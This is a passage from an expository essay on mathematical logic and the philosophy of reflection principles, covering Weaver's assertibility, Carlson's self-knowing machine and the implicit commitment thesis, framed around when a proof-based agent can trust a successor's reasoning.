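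The main objection to the licence is that the axioms set no minimum standard for what counts as a warrant. Any model of S becomes a model of S⁺ if we let every sentence be assertible, which makes "everything I prove is assertible" trivially true. So if S is consistent, S⁺ cannot prove that any particular sentence is unassertible, and the agent cannot rule such a model out.

This matters if S is consistent but unsound. For example, let S be PA + ¬Con(PA). S⁺ then proves that 0 = 1 is provable, and therefore assertible. Since everything follows from 0 = 1, S⁺ proves that every sentence is assertible, and the rule licenses every action. Without the rule, an agent with this theory would still make mistakes, such as waiting for the bell, but its theory would not justify every action. The licence is safe for arithmetical claims if S is sound, but the agent cannot prove that S is sound, so the designer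 has to make that judgement.

When a parent agent delegates to a successor, Weaver lets the parent accept a weaker conclusion than the successor must prove. For example, the successor might act only if S⁺ proves that its action leads to W⁸(G), while the parent needs only W⁹(G), where W⁸(G) is G with W in front eight times.

1. If the successor takes an action b, S⁺ proves "if the successor takes b, then W⁸(G)".
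2. This sentence is therefore assertible.
3. "The successor takes b" is also assertible, by capture.
4. By axiom 5, W⁸(G) is assertible, which is W⁹(G).

The successor can approve an agent that must prove W⁷(G), and so on, until some agent has to prove G itself. To make the chain endless, Weaver replaces the numbers with constants κ₁, κ₂, κ₃, ... and adds the axioms κ₁ = κ₂ + 1, κ₂ = κ₃ + 1, and so on. The axioms are consistent because ordinary numbers satisfy any finite subset of them, though no ordinary numbers satisfy them all, since the sequence would have to decrease forever.

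All the agents in this chain reason in the same theory, but they can procrastinate. Let G be "someone presses the button". Each agent can argue that the next one either presses the button or has a proof that leaving it unpressed leads to G with κ − 1 Ws in front, where κ is the agent's own constant. Both cases imply G with κ Ws in front, so every agent may leave the button unpressed. Weaver's safety result does not exclude this, because it covers only sentences with an ordinary number of Ws. Weaver told Muehlhauser that he preferred Fallenstein's parametric polymorphism to the other existing approaches, and that "something essential is missing" from the way the problem is posed.

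### Machines that know they are truthful

The debate over whether Gödel's theorems show that the human mind is not a machine raised the question of whether a machine can know its own truthfulness. *Gödel's incompleteness theorem and the Anti-Mechanist Argument* (2019) reports that William Reinhardt proved that an ideal knower cannot know which machine it is. He conjectured that it could still know that it is a machine, and Timothy Carlson proved this in 2000.

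Alexander (2013), in *Fast-collapsing theories*, states the axioms of Carlson's machine. Its language is that of arithmetic with a symbol K, where Kφ means "I know φ". The machine knows the laws of logic and the axioms of PA, draws the consequences of what it knows, and knows that it knows whatever it knows. It has two further schemes, and it knows all their instances:

- Truthfulness: for every x, if Kφ(x), then φ(x).
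- Mechanicalness: some program lists exactly the numbers x for which Kφ(x).

Carlson showed that all these axioms are true when the numbers are the ordinary natural numbers and Kφ means "φ follows from these axioms". So the machine knows exactly the theorems of its own theory, including, for each formula φ, the statement that φ is true if the machine knows it. In his 2020 paper *Self-referential theories*, Alexander calls this knowledge local because it is stated with one axiom for each formula. In the terms used for reflection, it is uniform over numbers, since each axiom covers all numbers, but no single sentence covers all formulas.

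The machine can have what Löb's theorem seems to forbid because it does not know which program lists its theorems. Suppose it did know, for a specific program e, that Kφ holds exactly when e lists φ. Let g be an arithmetical sentence equivalent to "e does not list g".

1. The machine reasons that if e lists g, then Kg, so by truthfulness g is true, and e does not list g. Therefore e does not list g.
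2. This conclusion is equivalent to g, so the machine now knows g.
3. Since e really lists everything the machine knows, e lists g.

The machine has concluded something false, so it is not truthful. Without knowing e, it cannot start the argument, because K attaches to formulas, not code numbers, and the diagonal lemma does not supply a sentence equivalent to its own negation under K.

Carlson's machine knows that it is consistent, in the sense that it knows ¬K(0 = 1), but it cannot prove the arithmetical sentence "e does not list 0 = 1", where e is its actual code. The machine also has a form of reflectively coherent quantified belief. If it knows that for every n it knows φ(n), truthfulness lets it conclude that every φ(n) is true. Weaver's impossibility proof does not apply, because that proof requires the machine to recognise that a contradiction in the list produced by e would be a contradiction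 in its own knowledge.

Carlson's proof must avoid circularity, because the truthfulness axioms are true only if all the theorems are true, including those that depend on these axioms. He divides knowledge into stages numbered by ordinals, and at each stage the machine knows the truthfulness only of earlier stages. The truth of each stage then follows from the truth of the earlier ones. At the multiples of ε₀, further stages add no new knowledge expressible with the earlier stages, so Carlson can remove the stage numbers at the end. His proof uses induction up to ε₀·ω. Alexander needs induction only up to ω·ω for a weaker version, in which the machine knows less about drawing consequences and lacks the axiom that it knows what it knows.

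By contrast, *A Dichotomy in Machine Knowledge* (2011) constructs a truthful machine that knows its exact code but does not know that it is truthful. The machine refers to its own code through the recursion theorem.

This tradeoff limits what Carlson's machine can delegate. A parent that builds a successor has the successor's code, so it can prove that the successor acts only if program e lists ok(b). If e is the parent's own program, the parent knows everything e lists, and truthfulness would give ok(b). But to apply truthfulness, the parent would have to recognise the successor as a copy of itself, and then it would know its own code.

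Alexander's 2020 paper extends the results to families of ranked machines. If a program can list the ranking and the ranking contains no endless descent, then all the machines can be truthful while each knows that it is truthful, knows the exact codes of all lower machines and that they are truthful, and knows that every machine has some code. A machine in such a family can approve any lower-ranked successor from the successor's code, but the line of successors must end.

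For rankings that descend forever, whether such a family exists depends on the machines' language. If the machines have a predicate for computable ordinals and know some basic facts about them, none exists. Without that predicate, some of these rankings work, although Alexander's proof does not produce one. But if the machines' theories contain PA, the Procrastination Theorem still rules out an infinite sequence in which each machine computes its lower-ranked successor.

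### Which of McGee's conditions to give up

Carlson's machine knows every instance of some general claims without knowing the claims themselves. For example, it knows of each number that the number does not code a contradiction in a much stronger consistent theory, but it does not know that no number does. *Visibility Theory* (2026) also avoids ω-inconsistency by rejecting the step from every instance to the general claim, for a predicate of its own.

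The Kripke–Feferman theory of truth, KF, does not include Introduction. It has separate axioms for the truth of negated sentences instead of the axiom that ¬φ is true exactly when φ is not true. KF proves that the liar λ and its negation are either both true or both not true. Many versions add an axiom that no sentence is true together with its negation. These versions prove that λ is not true, and they also prove λ, since λ is equivalent to that statement. But KF is much stronger than FS, as it recovers ε₀ levels of Tarski's hierarchy, while FS recovers only the finite levels.

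| Predicate | McGee's condition that fails | What the agent loses |
|---|---|---|
| "True" in FS | None | It proves that one of its theorems is not true, but cannot identify it |
| "True" in KF, with the added axiom | Introduction | It proves λ and also that λ is not true |
| "Assertible" in Weaver's system | Consistency | It cannot prove that anything is unassertible, or infer A from W(A) |
| "Known" for Carlson's machine | Generalisation | It cannot know its own code |

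Only the last two predicates allow an agent to endorse its own reasoning in general. Weaver's agent can apply its endorsement to a successor whose code it has read, because "everything S⁺ proves is assertible" refers to a specific formal theory. But it learns only that the successor's conclusions are assertible, and it needs a special licence to act on this. Carlson's machine can infer φ from Kφ, but it cannot use this inference for a successor it knows only as a program.

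## Is it irrational to accept each instance and withhold the general claim?

Gödel's second theorem limits what an agent can prove, but people believe many things they cannot prove in any particular theory. Nearly everyone who accepts PA also believes that it is consistent and would find it strange not to. An agent that accepts every proof in T may therefore already be committed to the soundness of T, even though T does not prove it.

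### The implicit commitment thesis

Feferman argued that no formal theory captures all of a person's mathematical beliefs, because accepting its axioms involves assumptions that the axioms do not state. Reflection principles make these assumptions explicit. *In Defense of the Implicit Commitment Thesis* (Brauer, 2022) takes the thesis from Walter Dean, who stated in 2014 that anyone who accepts the axioms of a theory is thereby committed to further statements, in the same language, that do not follow from the axioms.

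The thesis is plausible only if accepting a theory means believing that its axioms are true. If it meant only believing that the theory is consistent, we could accept PA + ¬Con(PA), which is consistent if PA is. But adding the statement that this theory is consistent would produce a contradiction, because that statement implies Con(PA).

### An argument from certainty

Brauer calls a statement mathematically certain if there are no mathematical grounds for doubting it. Philosophical worries about whether numbers exist are not mathematical grounds. Suppose an agent is certain of T's axioms under a description that lets it recognise them as statements it accepts, such as a finite list of axioms and schemes. Then, for any sentence φ, it can be certain of the instance of local reflection for φ.

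1. It is certain that if T proves φ and all the axioms of T hold, then φ holds.
2. It is certain that all the axioms of T hold.
3. If an implication and its "if" part are both certain, so is its "then" part.
4. Therefore "if T proves φ, then φ" is certain.

Brauer takes no position on uniform reflection. Extending the argument to it would apparently require the agent to know that every number has a numeral, which would allow the agent to rule out nonstandard models. Leaving uniform reflection out matters because repeating local reflection never yields it, no matter how many times.

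Line 2 also depends on an unstated step from instances to a general claim. PA has infinitely many induction axioms, and no sentence of arithmetic states that they all hold. Brauer therefore requires the agent to recognise induction as a scheme and to be disposed to accept every instance as an instance of that scheme. An agent that judged each induction axiom separately would not meet this requirement. The difficulty does not arise for a theory with finitely many axioms. Brauer's example is Robinson arithmetic, which has only the basic rules for the arithmetical symbols. But PA already proves uniform reflection for Robinson arithmetic, so an agent that accepts PA does not need Brauer's argument for that theory.

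Brauer also shows that nobody can be certain that a particular list of axioms and schemes yields exactly the statements they are certain of. Someone who was certain of this could also be certain that the list is consistent, but the list's consistency does not follow from the list. Carlson's machine fits this pattern, since it knows that it is truthful but not which program it is.

The argument doesn't extend easily to beliefs that are less than certain. If justification carries over from axioms to everything they prove, nobody can be justified in believing an inconsistent theory, since they would then be justified in believing 0 = 1. But people seem to have had good reasons to believe naive set theory before Bertrand Russell found a contradiction in it.

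Zicchetti (2023), in *Soundness arguments and transmission*, asks whether an argument from a theory to its own soundness can be cogent. The answer depends on a dispute that began with perception. Liberals hold that seeing a cup can justify you in believing it is there, even if you have no prior reason to think your eyes are reliable. Conservatives say you need that prior reason. If conservatives are right about mathematics, an agent needs a reason to trust T before T's axioms can justify anything, so it cannot get its first reason to trust T by arguing from those axioms.

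### Two arguments for uniform reflection

*Implicit Commitment in a General Setting* (Łełyk and Nicolai 2023) derives uniform reflection from two general principles about commitment. I(T) denotes the commitments of someone who accepts T.

- Invariance: if a fast program turns every proof in T into a proof of the same sentence in T′, and a weak theory of arithmetic proves this, then I(T′) includes I(T).
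- Reflection: if the weak theory proves that φ(n) is an axiom of T for every n, then I(T) contains "for every n, φ(n)".

The derivation relies on explicit reflection.

1. Let T′ be T with the extra axioms "if p codes a proof in T of φ(n), then φ(n)", for all numbers p and n.
2. By the Reflection principle, I(T′) contains "for all p and n, if p codes a proof in T of φ(n), then φ(n)". This is uniform reflection for φ.
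3. T already proves each extra axiom, and a fast program can write out the proofs. By Invariance, I(T) includes I(T′).
4. So I(T) contains uniform reflection for φ.

Each principle is weak by itself. Invariance holds if people have no commitments beyond T, and for many theories with axiom schemes, including PA, the Reflection principle alone adds no new theorems. Together they amount to the step from "T proves every instance" to the general claim. This is because Invariance lets us treat theorems as axioms, and the Reflection principle generalises from axioms.

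Someone who accepts every proof in T but not uniform reflection has to reject one of the principles. The Reflection principle is most plausible when a person accepts all the instances for the same reason, as with a familiar axiom scheme. The extra axioms of T′ have no such common reason, because T proves some of them from φ(n) and the others by checking that p does not code a proof of φ(n). A critic could therefore object that rewriting T as T′ creates a new commitment.

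The derivation also applies to unsound theories. Anyone who accepts PA + ¬Con(PA) is committed to uniform reflection for it, and so to a contradiction. Łełyk and Nicolai's principles describe what else people must accept if they accept a theory, but they do not help anyone decide whether to accept it.

Brauer mentions another argument, by Martin Fischer, which starts from a conception of the natural numbers and compares uniform reflection to a constructive version of the ω-rule. Shoenfield's version, in which a program supplies the premises, is still too strong for a realistic reasoner because it doesn't require the reasoner to know that the program works. Fischer adds this requirement. If T has what Artemov calls a selector proof of φ(0), φ(1), φ(2) and so on, a larger theory may include "for every n, φ(n)". Applying this rule to explicit reflection gives uniform reflection for T.

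The rule is attractive because people's understanding of the natural numbers goes beyond the axioms of PA. They are willing to use induction for any well-defined property of numbers, including properties that PA cannot express. Given a procedure that proves every φ(n), they can try to show by induction that every φ(n) is true. But they also need to know that what T proves is true, and the selector proof does not establish this, since even PA + 0 = 1 has selector proofs. The argument can therefore take an agent from the separate cases to the general claim if the agent already considers T correct. Zhang and Horsten (2023) recommend rules of the same kind for Paul Horwich's minimalist theory of truth, which has trouble proving general statements about truth.

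### Belief without a justification

Trust in a theory may not need an argument. In *On Reflection* (2021), Leon Horsten considers how people can come to know that a theory they already accept is consistent. Horsten argues that by reflecting on the theory, they can be warranted in believing it is consistent without having a justification for that belief.

This view relies on entitlement, which Brauer traces to Tyler Burge and Crispin Wright. Someone engaged in a project of inquiry may believe its presuppositions by default. If mathematical inquiry presupposes that our theory is consistent, we are entitled to believe that it is. Entitlement covers theories of which we are not certain, but philosophers generally consider it weaker than justification. Useful reasoning also may not require consistency. Rohit Parikh described "almost consistent" theories in 1971, in which every proof of a contradiction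 is too long for anyone to carry out. An entitlement to believe in consistency would be enough for a parent agent to delegate the reservoir, but not the delivery of the letter.

Cezary Cieśliński's approach uses a formal theory of what is believable. The theory assumes that whatever T proves is believable, and that a general claim is believable if all its instances are. T proves that it proves every case of explicit reflection, so every case is believable, and therefore so is uniform reflection. As with Weaver's assertibility, the agent still has to infer φ from "φ is believable". In *Reflecting on believability*, Głowacki and Łełyk (2024) object that this approach does not support the view that truth is an epistemically light notion. Critics of that view argue that a light notion should not lead to new theorems about other subjects, and Głowacki and Łełyk apply a generalised version of this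 argument to believability.

### Positions that accept a theory and stop there

Dean's objection to the thesis is that some coherent views of mathematics justify a theory and nothing stronger. He calls such theories epistemically stable. If accepting one of them committed people to a statement independent of it, the view would justify a stronger theory after all. Dean also points out that reflection principles are generally equivalent to strong forms of transfinite induction, and accepting ordinary arithmetic may not seem enough to commit people to those. Brauer finds this commitment plausible enough.

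One of Dean's examples is William Tait's account of finitism, in which a finitist recognises particular functions on numbers but has no general notion of a function. The finitist can accept each axiom of primitive recursive arithmetic (PRA), a theory that defines functions by simple recursions. But to accept PRA as a whole, they would have to understand that all such definitions are valid, and they cannot formulate this claim. Brauer replies that the thesis does not apply to such a finitist, since they cannot recognise any description of PRA as a description of what they accept. Tait's finitist therefore has pointwise trust without uniform trust and is not irrational.

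Daniel Isaacson's view of PA is a harder case. He holds that PA contains everything we can see to be true just by understanding the natural numbers. To see that PA's Gödel sentence is true, we also need the concept of provability and the belief that PA is consistent. Brauer concedes that a very intelligent animal might understand the axioms of PA and reason with them without a general concept of proof. Such an animal would not be committed to reflection, so Brauer restricts the thesis to creatures that have that concept.

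Neither exception helps the parent agent in Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's problem. The agent reads its successor's code and reasons about which sentences have proofs in T, so it has the concept of proof and a description of T's axioms. But like Carlson's machine, it might not recognise that this description fits its own theory.

Carlo Nicolai and Mario Piazza propose a compromise in *The Implicit Commitment for Arithmetical Theories*. According to Brauer, their core commitment is roughly to Tarski's axioms for truth. Without extra induction for sentences about truth, these axioms prove no new arithmetical theorems, so finitists and followers of Isaacson can accept them. But they are too weak to prove the soundness claim that a parent needs.

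### Weaver's objection to a reasoner who stops short

Weaver's *Predicativity beyond Gamma_0* (2005) describes a general problem with trying to state the exact limits of a rational person's beliefs. Suppose we can show that this person would accept every statement in some set. The person should be able to see this too, and could then accept something beyond the set, such as the claim that the set is consistent. So the set does not contain everything the person would accept.

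The example is predicativism, the view that sets must be built up from below. Feferman and Kurt Schütte independently concluded in the 1960s that predicative reasoning can reach every ordinal below Γ₀, an ordinal much larger than ε₀, but not Γ₀ itself. On their account, predicativists can prove that each member of a sequence γ₀, γ₁, γ₂, … with limit Γ₀ is well-ordered, and the step from γₙ to γₙ₊₁ is essentially the same every time. Weaver asks why someone who understands induction could not conclude that every γₙ is well-ordered, and therefore that Γ₀ is too.

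Georg Kreisel had replied that the general principle involves the concept of predicative proof, which has no place in predicative mathematics. Weaver answers that each instance involves the same concept. Another reply is that each proof in the sequence uses sets that the earlier proofs make available, so nobody can survey the whole sequence in advance. But predicativists already do something similar when they accept infinitely many finite levels of sets, each of which depends on the one before.

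Weaver argues that no coherent position accepts every ordinal below Γ₀ without accepting Γ₀. He doesn't conclude on these grounds that predicativists should accept Γ₀, but argues that the standard account does not justify even its individual steps. He repeats the argument in *Is set theory indispensable?* (2009). In *Predicative well-ordering* (2018), he adds that his opponents must say predicativists have an ability in every particular case but cannot recognise in general that they have it.

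PA itself stops short in this way, since it proves induction up to each tower of ωs but not up to their limit, ε₀. It reaches each tower by repeating one construction, and each repetition relies on induction for a more complicated formula. To cover all the steps with one ordinary induction, the hypothesis at each step would have to be that induction up to the current ordinal holds for every arithmetical formula, and no sentence of PA expresses this.

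Weaver allows for reasoners whose language is too limited to state what they are missing, so an agent confined to PA is not irrational. A person who understands "every arithmetical formula" does not have this excuse. Weaver finds it hard to imagine what beliefs would explain someone seeing that they could prove each statement but being unable to go on to accept them all. The agents in this literature behave this way because they may act only on theorems of T, whatever else they might have reason to believe.

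### Logical akrasia

Akrasia is the failure to act on one's own judgement. Philosophers also apply the word to beliefs. For example, a doctor is akratic if they think a dose is correct but also think it would be irrational to believe this. *Logical Akrasia* (Andersen 2024) extends the idea to people who rely on a principle that their own theory does not endorse. Such people are at least weakly akratic, and they are strongly akratic if the theory rejects the principle. One example is a logician who rejects the law of excluded middle but uses it to prove results about their own logic.

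People who use PA rely on its consistency, because an inconsistent theory cannot separate truths from falsehoods. Since PA does not prove Con(PA), they are weakly akratic. They can add Con(PA) as an axiom, but then they rely on the consistency of the larger theory. Andersen concludes that we must either be agnostic about the consistency of PA or accept akrasia at every level.

This kind of akrasia is fairly harmless. Andersen notes that it does not obviously violate the principle that people should not hold beliefs they consider irrational. It would if people should believe only the principles their theory proves, but Gödel's theorem makes this standard impossible to meet. Andersen suggests that a better standard is whether their practice as a whole can justify what they rely on.

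Agnosticism about Con(PA) is also consistent, although Andersen calls it extremely odd at best. An agnostic has no explanation for relying on PA's theorems. An agent that reasons in PA + ¬Con(PA) is in a worse position, because that theory proves its own inconsistency, and the agent is strongly akratic in relying on it.

### Believing that one's own beliefs are consistent

Schwarz, in *Gödel, Mechanism, Paradox* (2025), argues that people may be unable to take on the whole commitment. Suppose a program could list the mathematical sentences a person believes, and these are consistent with PA. Let B* contain everything PA can derive from them. The predicate "follows in PA from sentences that the person believes" satisfies the three conditions for Löb's theorem. So B* does not contain the sentence "0 = 1 does not follow in PA from sentences that the person believes", and since B* includes all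 the listed beliefs, the person does not believe that sentence either. Schwarz thinks the assumption about a program is unnecessary if people who believe something also believe that they believe it.

It seems to follow that nobody can consistently believe that their mathematical beliefs are consistent. In April 2026 a reader pointed out a gap in this step. Someone whose only mathematical belief is 0 = 0 can also believe that their mathematical beliefs are consistent, because this second belief is about a person and need not be mathematical. Schwarz accepted the point but still suspects there is a real paradox. Carlson's machine avoids the argument because its K attaches to formulas, whereas Schwarz's predicate applies to code numbers.

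Even if the gap can be closed, the implicit commitment thesis survives as long as the commitment concerns a theory the person has already accepted. They can accept PA, then Con(PA), then the consistency of PA + Con(PA). At each stage they believe that their earlier beliefs were consistent, without adding an arithmetical sentence that expresses the consistency of all their current beliefs.

### The preface paradox

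An agent that withholds the general claim might compare itself to the author in the preface paradox, which David Makinson described in 1965. The author reasonably doubts that every sentence in the book is true. If the book has 1,000 independent sentences and each has a 99.9% chance of being true, the chance that they are all true is about 37%.

Consistency is different because PA, if it is consistent, proves for each n that no number up to n codes a contradiction, so no small doubts remain to add up. Someone who has not done the calculations might give each unchecked number a tiny chance of coding a contradiction, and these chances could add up. But each chance disappears once they do the calculation, whereas the author still has some doubt about every sentence after checking it.

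The comparison does apply to mistakes in checking proofs. Andersen describes someone who correctly works through a long proof but knows that people often make errors in such proofs. Suppose an agent has a one in a million chance of misreading each proof. After ten million proofs, the chance that it has misread none of them is about 1 in 22,000, if the mistakes are independent. The agent should then doubt that all the proofs it has accepted are correct, even if it accepts uniform reflection for T, because uniform reflection is about what T proves and does not guarantee that the agent has read the proofs correctly.

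### What accepting reflection does to an agent

Suppose the agent accepts uniform reflection for T and now reasons in the enlarged theory T′. If T is PA, it can prove Con(PA) and that every Goodstein sequence reaches 0. It can also complete the Löbian argument for a successor that reasons in T. But it relies on the soundness of T′, which T′ does not prove. Łełyk and Nicolai reapply their principles to each enlarged theory, continuing through the transfinite ordinals. Each extension lets the agent prove more but leaves it with a new unproved claim about its own soundness.

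If T is sound, so is T′. But if T is PA + ¬Con(PA), T′ is inconsistent. An agent using T would have waited for a bell that never rings, while an agent using T′ can prove that any action achieves its goal. Uniform reflection can also make a theory inconsistent when all its arithmetical theorems are true. FS is such a theory, and uniform reflection would let it prove "for every n, γ[n] is true", which it refutes. A designer therefore cannot safely tell an agent to accept uniform reflection for whatever theory it uses.

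The agent also cannot use the proof criterion to decide whether to accept reflection. If it replaces T with T′, it rewrites itself, so it would first have to prove in T that the new version will achieve G. The general argument for this requires that T′ is sound, and therefore that T is sound, which T does not prove. Either the designer has to supply the new axioms, or the agent needs some rule other than proof in T for deciding what to accept.
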